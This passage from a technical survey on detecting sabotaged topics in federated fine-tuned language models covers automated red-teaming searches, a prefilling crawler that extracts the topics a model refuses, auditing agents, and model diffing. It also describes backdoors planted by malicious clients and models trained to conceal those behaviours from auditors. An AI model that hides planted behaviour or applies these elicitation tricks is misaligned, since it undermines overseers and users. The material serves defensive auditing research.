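A harmful answer would not be enough to identify the topic. Among 10,000 random prompts, about three would produce harmful answers because of the corruption. If the model also failed on 1% of the others, those three would be among about 100 unrelated failures. With a list, the failures on one topic appear together.

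A server doesn't have to fix the number of prompts in advance. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed a test that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It works like a series of bets that the two models behave differently. The bettor starts with one unit of money, and after each prompt the amount $W$ changes as follows:

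$$W_t = W_{t-1} \times \frac{1 + \phi(b_t) - \phi(b'_t)}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

Here $b_t$ and $b'_t$ are harm scores for the two models' answers, $\phi$ is a small neural network trained on the earlier scores, and $\epsilon$ is the largest acceptable change. If the models differ by no more than $\epsilon$, no betting strategy can make $W$ grow in expectation. When $W$ reaches 20, the server can report a change larger than $\epsilon$ with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

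Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models, saving ten versions of each as they did so, and tested the versions for toxic answers. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original nearly 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts to detect versions that had changed more. Its false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

The experiment tested one broad behaviour. If a server tested 45 topics separately and wanted to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, the winnings on a topic would have to reach 900 instead of 20. If winnings grow at a steady rate, that takes about 2.3 times as many prompts per topic, so searching many topics is practical.

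### How often the judge is wrong

The table above treats the judge as perfect. Recent measurements range from strong agreement with people to hardly better than chance:

- *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compared one judge with a person on 185 answers in English, Chinese and a mixture of languages. Their agreement on unsafe compliance had a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.
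- *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) had five judges vote on answers from models that handle sound and video. The majority matched the human verdict on harmfulness 89.6% of the time.
- *SARSteer* (2025) checked a judge on 500 answers from models that take spoken input. It wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe answers (13.7%) and missed 3 of 186 unsafe ones (1.6%).
- *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four widely used judges against human labels. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, they did only slightly better on average than a coin flip.

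The last result comes from an unusually hard test. Another judge had already flagged every answer as harmful, so the sample left out the plain refusals that are easy to label, and many answers came from attacks that distort a model's text. A server that sends plain requests would probably see fewer errors. But accuracy also varied with the model being tested and the kind of harm, so good results on the reference model don't guarantee good results on the merged one.

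If false alarms occurred at the rate in SARSteer, 14.5% of answers on a clean topic would appear harmful. A server that flags any topic with at least two such answers in ten would then flag about 44 of every 100 clean topics. Comparing the merged model with the reference model would solve this, but the server would need about 80 prompts per topic on each model to catch a rise in harmful answers from 1% to 30% with probability 0.95 while flagging one clean topic in 100.

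Other judges miss violations more often than they raise false alarms. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests answers against human-rights standards, reports this pattern for Grok, Gemini and the Arabic-focused model Fanar. With one set of instructions, Fanar's misses outnumbered its false alarms by about twenty to one. Misses matter more than false alarms for a server, because subtraction can't restore a harmful answer that the judge missed. If a judge misses half of the harmful answers, a 30% failure rate is measured as 15%, and the chance of seeing at least two harmful answers in ten falls from 0.85 to 0.46.

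Errors also depend on the topic. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six judges the same answers about violence and about regulated matters such as finance. The judges mostly agreed about violence. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the regulated advice unsafe, on the grounds that a model shouldn't give such advice at all, while the other judges were more lenient. GPT-4o Mini apparently gave every piece of advice the same safety verdict, in all six languages. Such a judge is consistent but would not detect advice that a client had corrupted. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right.

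### Topics finer than a category

An average over a category can hide one badly corrupted part, as in the earlier example of the Democratic Party. Zeng and colleagues found large differences within categories even in models that nobody had attacked. The models refused hate speech more consistently than any other category, and they mostly refused to write it when it targeted people for their age. But many of them often complied when the target was gender, occupation or genetic information.

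Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 800 templates for hateful requests and filled each one with 41 groups, which gave 32,800 prompts. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B refused more often when the target was Mexican than when it was American, Canadian or French. The models also refused more often for Jews and Muslims than for Taoists. A server that tests only the merged model might mistake one of these ordinary differences for sabotage, so it needs a reference rate for each group.

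Suppose the server spreads 1,000 hate-speech prompts evenly over those 41 groups, and the saboteur has raised the failure rate for one group from 1% to 30%. The rate for the whole category rises from 1% to only 1.7%. The standard error of the difference between the two models is about 0.5 points, so the rise could easily be chance. But if the server sorts the same answers by group, about seven of the 24 answers on the corrupted group will be harmful, where none or one would be normal. This requires no extra prompts, but each prompt needs a label for the group it names.

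Probing every topic stops being practical when the topics are combinations of groups. Khorramrouz and Levy's groups consist of 21 nationalities, ten religions, five genders and five sexual orientations, which make 5,250 combinations with one group from each category. At 20 prompts each, the server would need 105,000 prompts for each model. Their tests on 24 pairings show that how a model treats single groups doesn't fully predict how it treats a combination. For some pairings, GPT-4o refused more often than it did for either group alone.

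Covering several languages multiplies the number of topics again. AILuminate 1.0 was in English only. MLCommons now also offers it in French and is developing Chinese and Hindi versions. If a saboteur corrupted only the model's answers in Hindi, the model might therefore pass the whole benchmark. *SalamahBench* (2026) uses the MLCommons categories to test Arabic models by dialect, and a server could take the same approach for the languages its clients use.

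Wording within a language also affects whether a model complies. Xie and colleagues rewrote each of their 440 prompts in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings, persuasive appeals and translations, and found that compliance varied considerably. A server could vary the wording across its prompts instead of testing every prompt in every form. It would have less evidence about each wording, but it would be less likely to miss a topic than if all its prompts were worded alike.

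### Topics that no harm list contains

A set of harmful prompts won't reveal an attack that makes the model refuse harmless requests, like the ones on lawyers and gamers that Al Mamun and colleagues tested. The merged model might even look safer on those prompts. Few benchmarks check for this. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) examined 40 benchmarks for models that carry out tasks and found only one that explicitly measured refusals of harmless requests.

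The server could write its own list of ordinary subjects, such as occupations, political parties, hobbies and nationalities. Strong refusals take few prompts to detect. Suppose the model refuses 90% of harmless requests on the target subject and 2% on others. If the server sent three prompts per subject and flagged any subject with at least two refusals, it would catch the target with probability 0.97 and flag about one clean subject in 850. Testing 1,000 subjects would take 3,000 prompts. A list that long would probably include lawyers and gamers, even if nobody suspected either.

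The 2% figure won't hold everywhere, so the server needs the reference model here too. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hateful text in a harmless way. They refused between 2.7% and 32.5% of the requests, depending on the model and the dataset, and refused most often on a dataset whose texts often named ethnic or social groups. Without a reference, a server that tested a sensitive subject might blame a client for refusals that the model produced from the start.

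Harms that nobody has named are harder to cover. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 tested only known risks with predetermined prompts or triggers, 33 searched for new examples of risks that researchers already expected, and five dealt with risks that were documented in other fields but rarely tested. Only two could reveal risks that nobody had foreseen. Just 72 of the 210 stated which risks they left out, so combining several benchmarks may leave gaps that the server's operator doesn't know about.

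### Letting a model write the probes

A language model can write thousands of prompts in an afternoon, but researchers usually tell it what to write about. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus write prompts for each of their 314 risks, and people then corrected the results over several rounds. *MCBench* (2026) asked a model to list every subcategory it could in a given category of harm. Both methods can make a list more detailed. A model told to expand "hate" might well produce the 41 groups that Khorramrouz and Levy tested, but nothing in the instruction calls for a topic outside the category.

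The server could instead ask the model to name harms that are missing from the list. The model might not be able to, because it learned about harm from much the same public discussion that produced the lists. None of these papers tested this. A server could test it by hiding ten of AIR-Bench's 45 categories, asking a model what was missing and counting how many of the ten it named. Even a good result might overstate the model's ability, because AIR-Bench has been public since 2024 and may have been in its training data.

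Models can also refuse to write the prompts that a server needs. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues asked GPT-4o Mini to adapt existing test prompts to other countries and cultures, it adapted those about financial decisions and regulated advice but refused several about violence and crime. The researchers wrote the violence and crime variations by hand and ended up with 56 prompts, compared with 300 on the other subjects. If a server doesn't check for refusals, its automatically written set could have the fewest prompts on the most dangerous topics. A generator with fewer restrictions would help, as would counting the usable prompts on each topic before testing.

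The judge may also need instructions specific to the topic. Zeng and colleagues gave their judge separate instructions for each risk and reached a kappa of 0.86 against human labels, compared with 0.69 in an earlier study that used one set of instructions for everything. The two studies judged different answers, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap. But for a topic that nobody has listed, the server can give the judge only general instructions.

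## Can automated red-teaming find a topic that nobody listed?

In automated red-teaming, a language model writes the prompts, and each answer influences which prompts come next, unlike in a fixed set of probes. The search can therefore reach topics that nobody listed. However, most of the published methods below search within harm categories that people chose beforehand. One method recovers topics without such a list, but it looks for topics that a model refuses, so a server would have to adapt it to catch a model that has begun to write hate speech.

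### What following up adds

In the previous section's example, the server got 10,000 answers to random prompts. About three were harmful answers caused by the corruption, mixed in with about 100 ordinary failures.

Suppose the server writes ten new prompts on the subject of each failure and keeps the subject if at least two of them produce harmful answers. At the same failure rates (30% on the corrupted topic and 1% elsewhere), each lead on the corrupted topic is kept with probability 0.85 and each false lead with probability 0.004. With about 1,000 extra prompts, the server has a 92% chance of finding the topic and will usually have no false leads left.

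In practice, false leads would survive follow-up prompts more often, because a clean model that fails on one prompt is likely to fail on similar ones. The server can remove many of these false leads by giving the same follow-up prompts to the reference model.

### Searches that reward new prompts

A search can also learn from its results. Researchers train an attacker model by reinforcement learning: it writes a prompt, gets a reward if the target's answer is harmful, and becomes more likely to write prompts of that kind. The drawback is that an attacker that has found a few successful prompts tends to repeat them. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, added rewards for novelty. Their attacker $\pi$ learns to maximise

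$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x \mid z) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)\Big]$$

Here $z$ is a starting text, $x$ is the prompt that the attacker writes from it, and $R(y)$ scores the harm in the target's answer $y$. The KL term keeps the attacker close to an ordinary language model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so that it doesn't write gibberish. The next term rewards randomness. The last one rewards novelty, which Hong and colleagues measured in two ways. One penalises word sequences that appeared in earlier prompts. The other compares sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning:

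$$B_{\cos}(x) = -\sum_{x' \in \mathcal{X}} \cos\big(\phi(x), \phi(x')\big)$$

where $\phi$ is the embedding and $\mathcal{X}$ contains all the earlier prompts.

The attacker was GPT-2, a small model with 137 million parameters. It wrote more varied prompts than earlier attackers trained by reinforcement learning, and it drew about as many toxic answers or more. It also drew toxic answers from a LLaMA2 model that had been through extensive safety training.

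However, Hong and colleagues used a hate-speech classifier to decide what counted as harmful. That classifier would suit the running example, but whoever chose it would already have thought of hate speech. If a client had corrupted the model's tax advice instead, the bad advice would earn no reward, so the attacker would not be trained to elicit it. The scoring rule therefore limits which harms a search can find, even if its prompts are unrestricted.

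### New wordings and new topics

Automated red-teaming can produce prompts that are worded differently but repeat the same topic. Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *RedTopic* that, when attacking GPT-4o, one earlier method kept producing prompts about hackers and another, CALM, kept producing prompts about assassins. CALM's prompts were nearly as varied as RedTopic's in their word sequences (0.209 against 0.219), but far less varied in topic (0.011 against 0.139).

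Ding and colleagues measured topics with embeddings from Llama Guard, a model that screens prompts and answers for harm. If $e$ is the embedding of a prompt and its answer, and $e_1, \dots, e_k$ are the most similar embeddings among the other attacks, the topic diversity is

$$D_{\text{topic}} = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \cos(e, e_j)$$

They checked the measure on existing attack prompts. Sets that used one template for many topics scored 0.11 to 0.15, and sets that used many templates for one topic scored 0.03 to 0.05. Ordinary sentence embeddings tended to reverse this order, giving the many-topic sets 0.21 to 0.27 and the single-topic sets 0.26 to 0.50. A server that used them could therefore mistake a search stuck on one subject for a broad one.

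RedTopic's attacker begins each attempt with a harmless snippet from Reddit, rather than a list of harms, and writes a harmful request that fits the situation. The reward combines how harmful the answer is, how well the request fits the snippet and how diverse the topics are. One of its prompts for GPT-4o asked for a rap insulting a blind person, so the attacker can reach something close to hate speech without being given that topic. When the researchers replaced the snippets with the names of broad hazards, the topics became more varied but far fewer attacks worked.

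Ding and colleagues report that RedTopic finds 50% more topic-level weaknesses than existing methods for the same number of attempts. They calculate this figure by adding up diversity scores over successful attacks rather than counting separate topics. They also didn't plant a weakness and check whether the search found it, so the chance of finding any particular topic is unknown.

The measure itself probably misses some differences between topics too. Llama Guard sorts text into a short list of hazards, so it probably doesn't place abuse of lawyers far from abuse of gamers. A search that had already found one might get almost no credit for finding the other.

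### Searches that fill a grid

Another way to force variety is to give every category its own place. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, used a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles, such as role play or misspelling. Each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt found so far for that combination. The search repeats these steps:

1. It draws a prompt from the grid and chooses a different cell to fill, favouring cells whose prompts are still weak.
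2. A language model rewrites the prompt to suit the new cell.
3. If the result is too similar to the original, the search discards it.
4. The target answers the new prompt, and a judge model compares this answer with the target's answer to the prompt already in the cell.
5. The prompt with the more harmful answer keeps the cell.

After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the prompts in the grid drew unsafe answers from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% did from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The search did worse when the researchers allowed rewriting only within a cell, which suggests that a prompt for one kind of harm often helps find prompts for others.

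These high success rates make the method less useful for finding a corrupted topic. Nobody had tampered with the models, yet the search broke them in nearly every cell. If a client had corrupted the model on hate speech, the finished grid would look much the same. The server would learn more by recording how quickly each cell gave way, or by searching for prompts on which the merged model behaves worse than the reference model. In the notation above, that would mean replacing $R(y)$ with

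$$R(y') - R(y_0)$$

where $y'$ is the merged model's answer and $y_0$ is the reference model's answer to the same prompt. A trick that works on both models would then earn nothing. Hong, Samvelyan, Ding and their colleagues all rewarded harm in a single model, so this version still needs testing. It would also double the number of answers to generate.

Later methods have mostly kept a list of categories. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) takes its categories from Llama Guard and its attack styles from Samvelyan and colleagues. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) takes its categories and starting prompts from HarmBench. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which tests AI agents, covered all nine of its risk categories and all 12 attack strategies within its first 500 successful attacks, but people had chosen those categories in advance. *CART* (2026) gives the attacker a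 risk category and instructions to vary the setting, persona, language and other details. That could lead it to a particular ethnic group within the hate category, but not to a category missing from the list.

Attackers rewarded only for success still become repetitive. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker three times against a defender that was also learning. After 24 updates, the attacker's success rate had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points, but its attacks had only 61% to 63% of their original variety. In two of the runs, variety had risen early on, to 1.41 and 1.66 times the starting level. The measure compares different attacks on the same requested behaviour, so it shows a loss of variety in wording and tactics but does not measure variety in topics. The result still suggests that a server should start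 each search with a fresh attacker instead of training one attacker through 100 rounds of merging.

### Asking the model what it refuses

The server can have the model produce the topics instead of guessing them. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) built a crawler that does this for topics a model refuses to discuss. The crawler depends on prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting the model continue. A model that would refuse to list its forbidden topics may still complete a list that has already been started.

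The crawler works as follows:

1. It starts with a single seed term, "a sensitive topic".
2. It asks the model about the seed and prefills the start of a list of forbidden topics. It keeps the first ten terms that the model adds.
3. It removes duplicates by comparing embeddings, with a similarity threshold that the researchers set using 154 hand-labelled pairs.
4. For each new term, it has the model write six requests for help and then answer them. A term counts as refused if the model refuses to write or to answer at least half of the requests.
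5. It adds the refused terms to the pool of seeds, draws one at random and repeats the process.

A language model then groups the terms into topics. Next, the tested model compares pairs of terms, and the crawler uses these comparisons to rank the terms by sensitivity.

Rager and colleagues first tested the crawler on Tulu-3-8B, whose published safety training data covers 36 topics that the model should refuse. With a budget of 1,000 prompts, the crawler found 31 of them according to the abstract, although the results by category add up to 30, or 83%. Asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 28 and took fewer prompts.

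Both approaches found all 16 topics concerning harm, privacy and misinformation. Most of the topics they missed were about the manner of a request, such as sharing a dream or asking for a recommendation. This suggests that the approaches are useful for finding well-known harms, but less useful for finding that a model has stopped helping lawyers. "Lawyers" isn't a sensitive topic, so a model completing a list of sensitive topics is unlikely to mention it. The server could start the crawl from occupations, parties and hobbies instead, since Rager and colleagues note that the choice of seeds can steer it.

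If the crawler reaches "lawyers", its refusal test should work well. A model that refuses 90% of requests about lawyers will refuse at least three of the test's six requests with probability 0.999. Al Mamun and colleagues got a refusal rate of 58.75% with one malicious client that altered only its data, and at that rate the probability is still 0.80.

The crawler has also found refusals that a developer missed. DeepSeek-R1-70B, a reasoning model, declines many questions about Chinese politics. The crawler found these topics, which direct questions did not reveal. Perplexity had released a version of the model that it had tested on a fixed benchmark and described as free of this censorship. The crawler found ten groups of topics that this version still refused, nearly all politically sensitive in China.

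The refusals appeared only when the model's parameters were stored in 8-bit form to save memory, and Perplexity had tested the full-precision model. Its benchmark might have caught the problem in the 8-bit version, so this result doesn't prove that a search beats a fixed list. The more practical lesson for a server is to test the exact model that it will release.

The crawler also returns topics that the model ought to refuse, so the server has to compare the results with the reference model. Crawling both models and subtracting one list from the other would be unreliable. If both models refused the same 36 topics and each crawl independently found 83% of them, about five topics would appear only in the merged model's list by chance. A better method would be to crawl only the merged model and then run the six-request test on the reference model for each refused term.

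### Finding topics that the model no longer refuses

In the running example, the model has become too willing to answer. A crawl of the merged model for refusals would miss hate speech precisely because the model no longer refuses it. However, the reference model does refuse it, so the server could run the search the other way round:

1. It crawls the reference model and keeps the terms that this model refuses.
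2. A separate model writes six clearly harmful requests for each term.
3. The merged model answers them.
4. A judge model flags any term on which at least three answers are harmful.

If the crawl produces 300 terms, the server would need 1,800 prompts to test each new version of the merged model, but it could reuse the list of terms from round to round. If the merged model complies with 60% of requests on hate speech and 4% of requests on other subjects, the test would flag a hate-speech term with probability 0.82. On average, it would also flag about one clean term every three rounds by chance.

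Step 2 uses a separate model to write the requests because a refusal to write them would leave a gap in this test, whereas the original crawler treats such a refusal as evidence. The requests also have to be harmful, because counting answers to innocent questions about hate speech as failures would hide the real change.

Asking the merged model to list its forbidden topics might also help. Tian and colleagues found that models which comply with harmful requests often still represent those requests as harmful internally. The merged model might therefore list hate speech as forbidden but write it anyway, and this mismatch would identify the topic without a reference model.

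Rager and colleagues tested neither of these variations. Both can find only topics that some version of the model treats as forbidden. If a client taught the model subtly wrong tax advice, the reference model would still answer tax questions, so its refusals would not reveal the topic.

### Agents that audit a fine-tuned model

An auditing agent is a language model that plans its own investigation and uses tools to carry it out. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes one built for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. The agent can question both the original and the fine-tuned model, read or summarise the training data, run Python code, and run the 330 harmful prompts in HEx-PHI. It can also adapt those prompts to a suspected attack, for instance by adding a trigger it has seen in the data. At the end, it gives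 the fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10.

The researchers ran the agent 20 times on each of 13 fine-tuned models, eight with an attack and five without. With all its tools, it detected 56.2% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. A federated server lacks the training data, and the results were much worse without it:

| Tools available to the agent | Attacks detected at 1% false positives | At 5% false positives | AUROC |
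|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Harm benchmark | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Questions, training data and benchmark | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| All tools except Python | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| All tools | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

A federated server can use only the tools in the top two rows. An agent that could only ask questions detected attacks barely more often than it raised false alarms. The benchmark did better, but it is a fixed list. Egler and colleagues didn't report results for using the two together.

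The figures probably understate what the agent could do in the running example, because the researchers chose attacks that mostly stay hidden from plain questions. Some models misbehaved only when the request was in a cipher, and others needed a trigger or a particular system prompt. The agent often learned the cipher, trigger or prompt from the training data and then used it to question the model. If a model writes hate speech in response to a plain request, an agent only has to think of asking for it. If the saboteur added a trigger, the low figures would be more representative.

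The detection rates at a 1% false positive rate are also unstable. Each set of tools had only 100 audits of benign models, so a single false positive already reaches the 1% limit. This may be why removing Python cut the detection rate from 56.2% to 4.2% at the 1% limit but made almost no difference at 5%.

Some of the false positives were arguably correct. The agent detected that a model trained on harmless text in Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests. Egler and colleagues had to count this as an error because they were looking for attackers, but such a detection would help a server find damaged topics, whether or not the damage was deliberate.

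An audit that used questions and training data cost about a dollar. At that price, auditing the merged model after each of 100 rounds would cost about $100 and raise about one false alarm at the 1% false positive rate. Auditing ten clients' adapters in every round would cost about $1,000 and raise about ten false alarms. An agent that reviewed ten earlier audits and investigated further raised detection from 5.6% to 49.4% with no false positives, but it cost at least ten times as much as a single audit and also used the training data.

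### Naming a planted behaviour

Egler and colleagues scored only the agent's risk rating. The agent also wrote a report that often explained the attack, but they didn't measure how often the explanation was right. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured whether an agent could name the problem.

Their work follows earlier exercises at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In one, three of four human teams found an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. Other Anthropic researchers then replaced the human teams with agents so that they could repeat the test as often as they liked. AuditBench extends this from a single model to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions or criticising proposed laws on AI.

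The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with example chats or with documents describing it, and then trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. The agent had no access to the training data, which makes the test closer to a federated server's position. But it was told that every model had a planted behaviour, and the test included no clean models that could reveal false alarms.

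With ordinary chat alone, the agent named the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. It did best with black-box tools, which work through prompts and answers. In the best of these, a second model wrote many varied prompts, and the target then continued a raw text (58.0% of runs), wrote what a user might say (53.2%) or completed a prefilled answer (51.6%). White-box tools, which read or change the model's activations, helped less. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse with them than with chat alone.

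The overall figures are too optimistic for the running example. The best tools worked mainly on models that had learned from documents describing their behaviour, whereas a saboteur would more likely train on examples of hate speech. On models trained with example chats and the stronger training against confession, average success was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A malicious client could add training against confession, though a careless one would have no reason to.

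Having the model write a user's message seems especially promising for a server without data. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Ordinary chat rarely revealed it, because the agent had no reason to claim to work there. When the model wrote the user's side of the conversation, it produced users who said they were from Anthropic, and the agent tested how the model treated them. This worked in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The second version was trained on example chats in which only the assistant's side counted towards the training loss, so the method can work even without directly training the model to imitate users.

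A server could try the same method on the merged model and look for topics that don't appear in the reference model's output. If the merged model produced requests to insult an ethnic group, the server would have a topic to test. But the method could also reproduce parts of honest clients' private messages.

Two other results show how an agent's starting assumptions can mislead it. Sheshadri and colleagues gave some agents transcripts from Petri, an Anthropic tool that turns short instructions into test conversations, and those agents succeeded in only 30.9% of runs. Petri's 106 default instructions mostly concern sabotage and similar dangers, and many agents pursued these ideas instead of exploring for themselves. In another case, Petri's summaries accurately described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but agents mistook this for flattery.

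### What each method requires and returns

The methods are used to answer different questions, so their success rates aren't directly comparable. The costs are also for testing a single model, and a server would have to repeat the tests as the merged model changes.

| Method | What it assumes | Reported cost | What it returns | Result against a known answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for varied topics (Ding and colleagues) | A judge that recognises the harm, and a model that separates topics | 10,240 prompts | Failing prompts to sort into topics | Not tested |
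| Grid search (Samvelyan and colleagues) | A list of categories, and a judge | 2,000 iterations | Failing prompts in listed categories | Not tested |
| Crawler (Rager and colleagues) | Prefilling, and a model that refuses the topic | 1,000 prompts | Ranked topics | 30 or 31 of 36 topics |
| Risk-scoring agent (Egler and colleagues) | The training data, for good results | About $1 with questions and training data | An alarm, with written reasons | 1.4% or 19.4% of attacks without the data, 56.2% with it |
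| Investigating agent (Sheshadri and colleagues) | That the model has a planted behaviour | About 25,000 tokens of the agent's own text | Ten guesses at the behaviour | 35.5% with chat, 58.0% with the best tool |

For induced refusals, the crawler is the best starting point, because it returns topics without needing a list or training data. For harmful compliance, the reversed crawl looks more direct than a novelty search, provided the reference model used to refuse the topic. An investigating agent makes most sense when there is already some other reason to suspect the model, since AuditBench doesn't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean one.

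None of the five studies in the table tested a model merged from many clients. AuditBench comes closest, because each of its models adds together two LoRA adapters, one for the planted behaviour and one for concealing it. But the same researchers trained both adapters, the second on top of the first, whereas in a federation the other clients' adapters would come from unrelated work.

Merging may make little difference to methods that test behaviour. If the merged model writes hate speech 60% of the time when asked, a few requests will usually reveal this, however many clients contributed. Merging is more likely to hinder the method of having the model write users' messages, because the saboteur's examples would be mixed with letters, code and contracts from nine honest clients. The server might have to generate many more messages before one about hate speech appeared, and it would still need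 to recognise that message as a lead.

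## Do the weights or activations reveal the topic?

The searches described so far use the model's answers. A server can also compare the model's weights or activations before and after an update, which researchers call model diffing. This requires no prompts on the corrupted topic and no judge model. Model diffing has often revealed the subject of a model's training data when the data covered only one. It works less well on models trained on mixed data, and a merged model always comes from a mixture.

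### What changes on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that a narrowly fine-tuned model carries a trace of its subject even while it reads text about something else. Their method works as follows:

1. They give the original and the fine-tuned model the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text.
2. At the middle layer, they record the activations for the first five tokens (words or parts of words) of each sample. They subtract one model's activations from the other's and average the result over all the samples $x$:

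$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_x \big(h'_j(x) - h^0_j(x)\big)$$

3. They insert this average difference into a prompt that makes a model repeat words, and note which words the model predicts.
4. They also add the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers 20 everyday requests, as strongly as they can without making the answers incoherent.

One of their models was a Qwen2.5-7B trained on risky financial advice. Step 3 produced words such as "stocks" and "investments". In step 4, they asked the model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, and it recommended high-growth stocks instead.

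Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned bad medical, financial or sports advice, six played a word-guessing game, and one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers. An agent based on GPT-5 received the results and guessed what each model had learned. A second model graded the guesses from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant that the agent had found the broad subject, but for the bad-advice models it could also mean that the agent had noticed the advice was bad.

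| What the agent had | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The bad-advice models are closest to the running example. The activation differences alone reliably revealed these models' harmful data or strange behaviour in three of the six cases.

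To see why unrelated text reveals anything, split the change in activations on a text $x$ into two parts:

$$\delta(x) = c + e(x)$$

The part $c$ is the same for every text, while $e(x)$ depends on the text and roughly averages out over unrelated samples, so the average difference is close to $c$. A model trained only on investment advice can reduce its loss by leaning towards investment on every text, which makes $c$ large.

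Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the part of the activations along $\bar\delta$ with the original model's values. The three models they tested then did worse on their fine-tuning data, and two of them did better on unrelated text. This suggests that the constant shift $\bar\delta$ is a form of overfitting. If a saboteur's training affects the model only when a prompt mentions an ethnic group, the change is in $e(x)$, and this method could miss it.

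Other diffing methods look for changes that appear only on some inputs. A crosscoder, for example, learns one set of internal features for both models and looks for features that only one of them uses. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) recommends starting with a crosscoder when searching for unknown behaviours, then running other tests. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the method for narrow fine-tuning.

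### Singular vectors of the weight difference

The weights contain a conditional change whether or not any text brings it out. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look for it with singular value decomposition, which splits a weight difference into simple parts:

$$\Delta W = W' - W_0 = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

Each part responds to one input direction $v_i$ and pushes the output along one direction $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. The vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$ have length 1, and the strongest parts come first.

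A LoRA adapter of rank 1 has only one such part. Leaving out the constant $\alpha/r$, suppose the saboteur's adapter is

$$B = \begin{pmatrix}3\\0\\4\end{pmatrix},\quad A = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix},\quad BA = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1.8 & 2.4\\ 0&0&0\\ 0&2.4&3.2\end{pmatrix}$$

Then $\sigma = 5$, $u = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$ and $v = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$, and the adapter changes the layer's output for input $x$ by

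$$\Delta W x = 5\,(v \cdot x)\,u$$

In this example, we suppose that the three input numbers measure business language, mentions of an ethnic group and requests for abuse. Single numbers in a real model rarely have such clear meanings. To calculate the last column, we assume that the rest of the activation has length 10 and is at right angles to $u$.

| Prompt | $x$ | $v \cdot x$ | Change in output | Cosine with $u$ |
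|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business letter | $(1, 0, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Polite question about the group | $(0, 1, 0)$ | 0.6 | $3u$ | 0.29 |
| Request for abuse of the group | $(0, 0.71, 0.71)$ | 0.99 | $4.95u$ | 0.44 |

The server can calculate $u$ and $v$ without any prompts. But to learn what they mean, it needs text that activates them, and business letters don't activate them.

Zhong and Raghunathan take the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices in every layer. While the model handles ordinary conversations, they record the lowest and highest cosine between its activations and each direction. They flag any new conversation with a cosine outside the recorded range, then widen the range to include it. If conversations arrive in random order, the $n$-th one has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions,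 the rate of false alarms is therefore at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the bound falls to 1% after 256,000 conversations.

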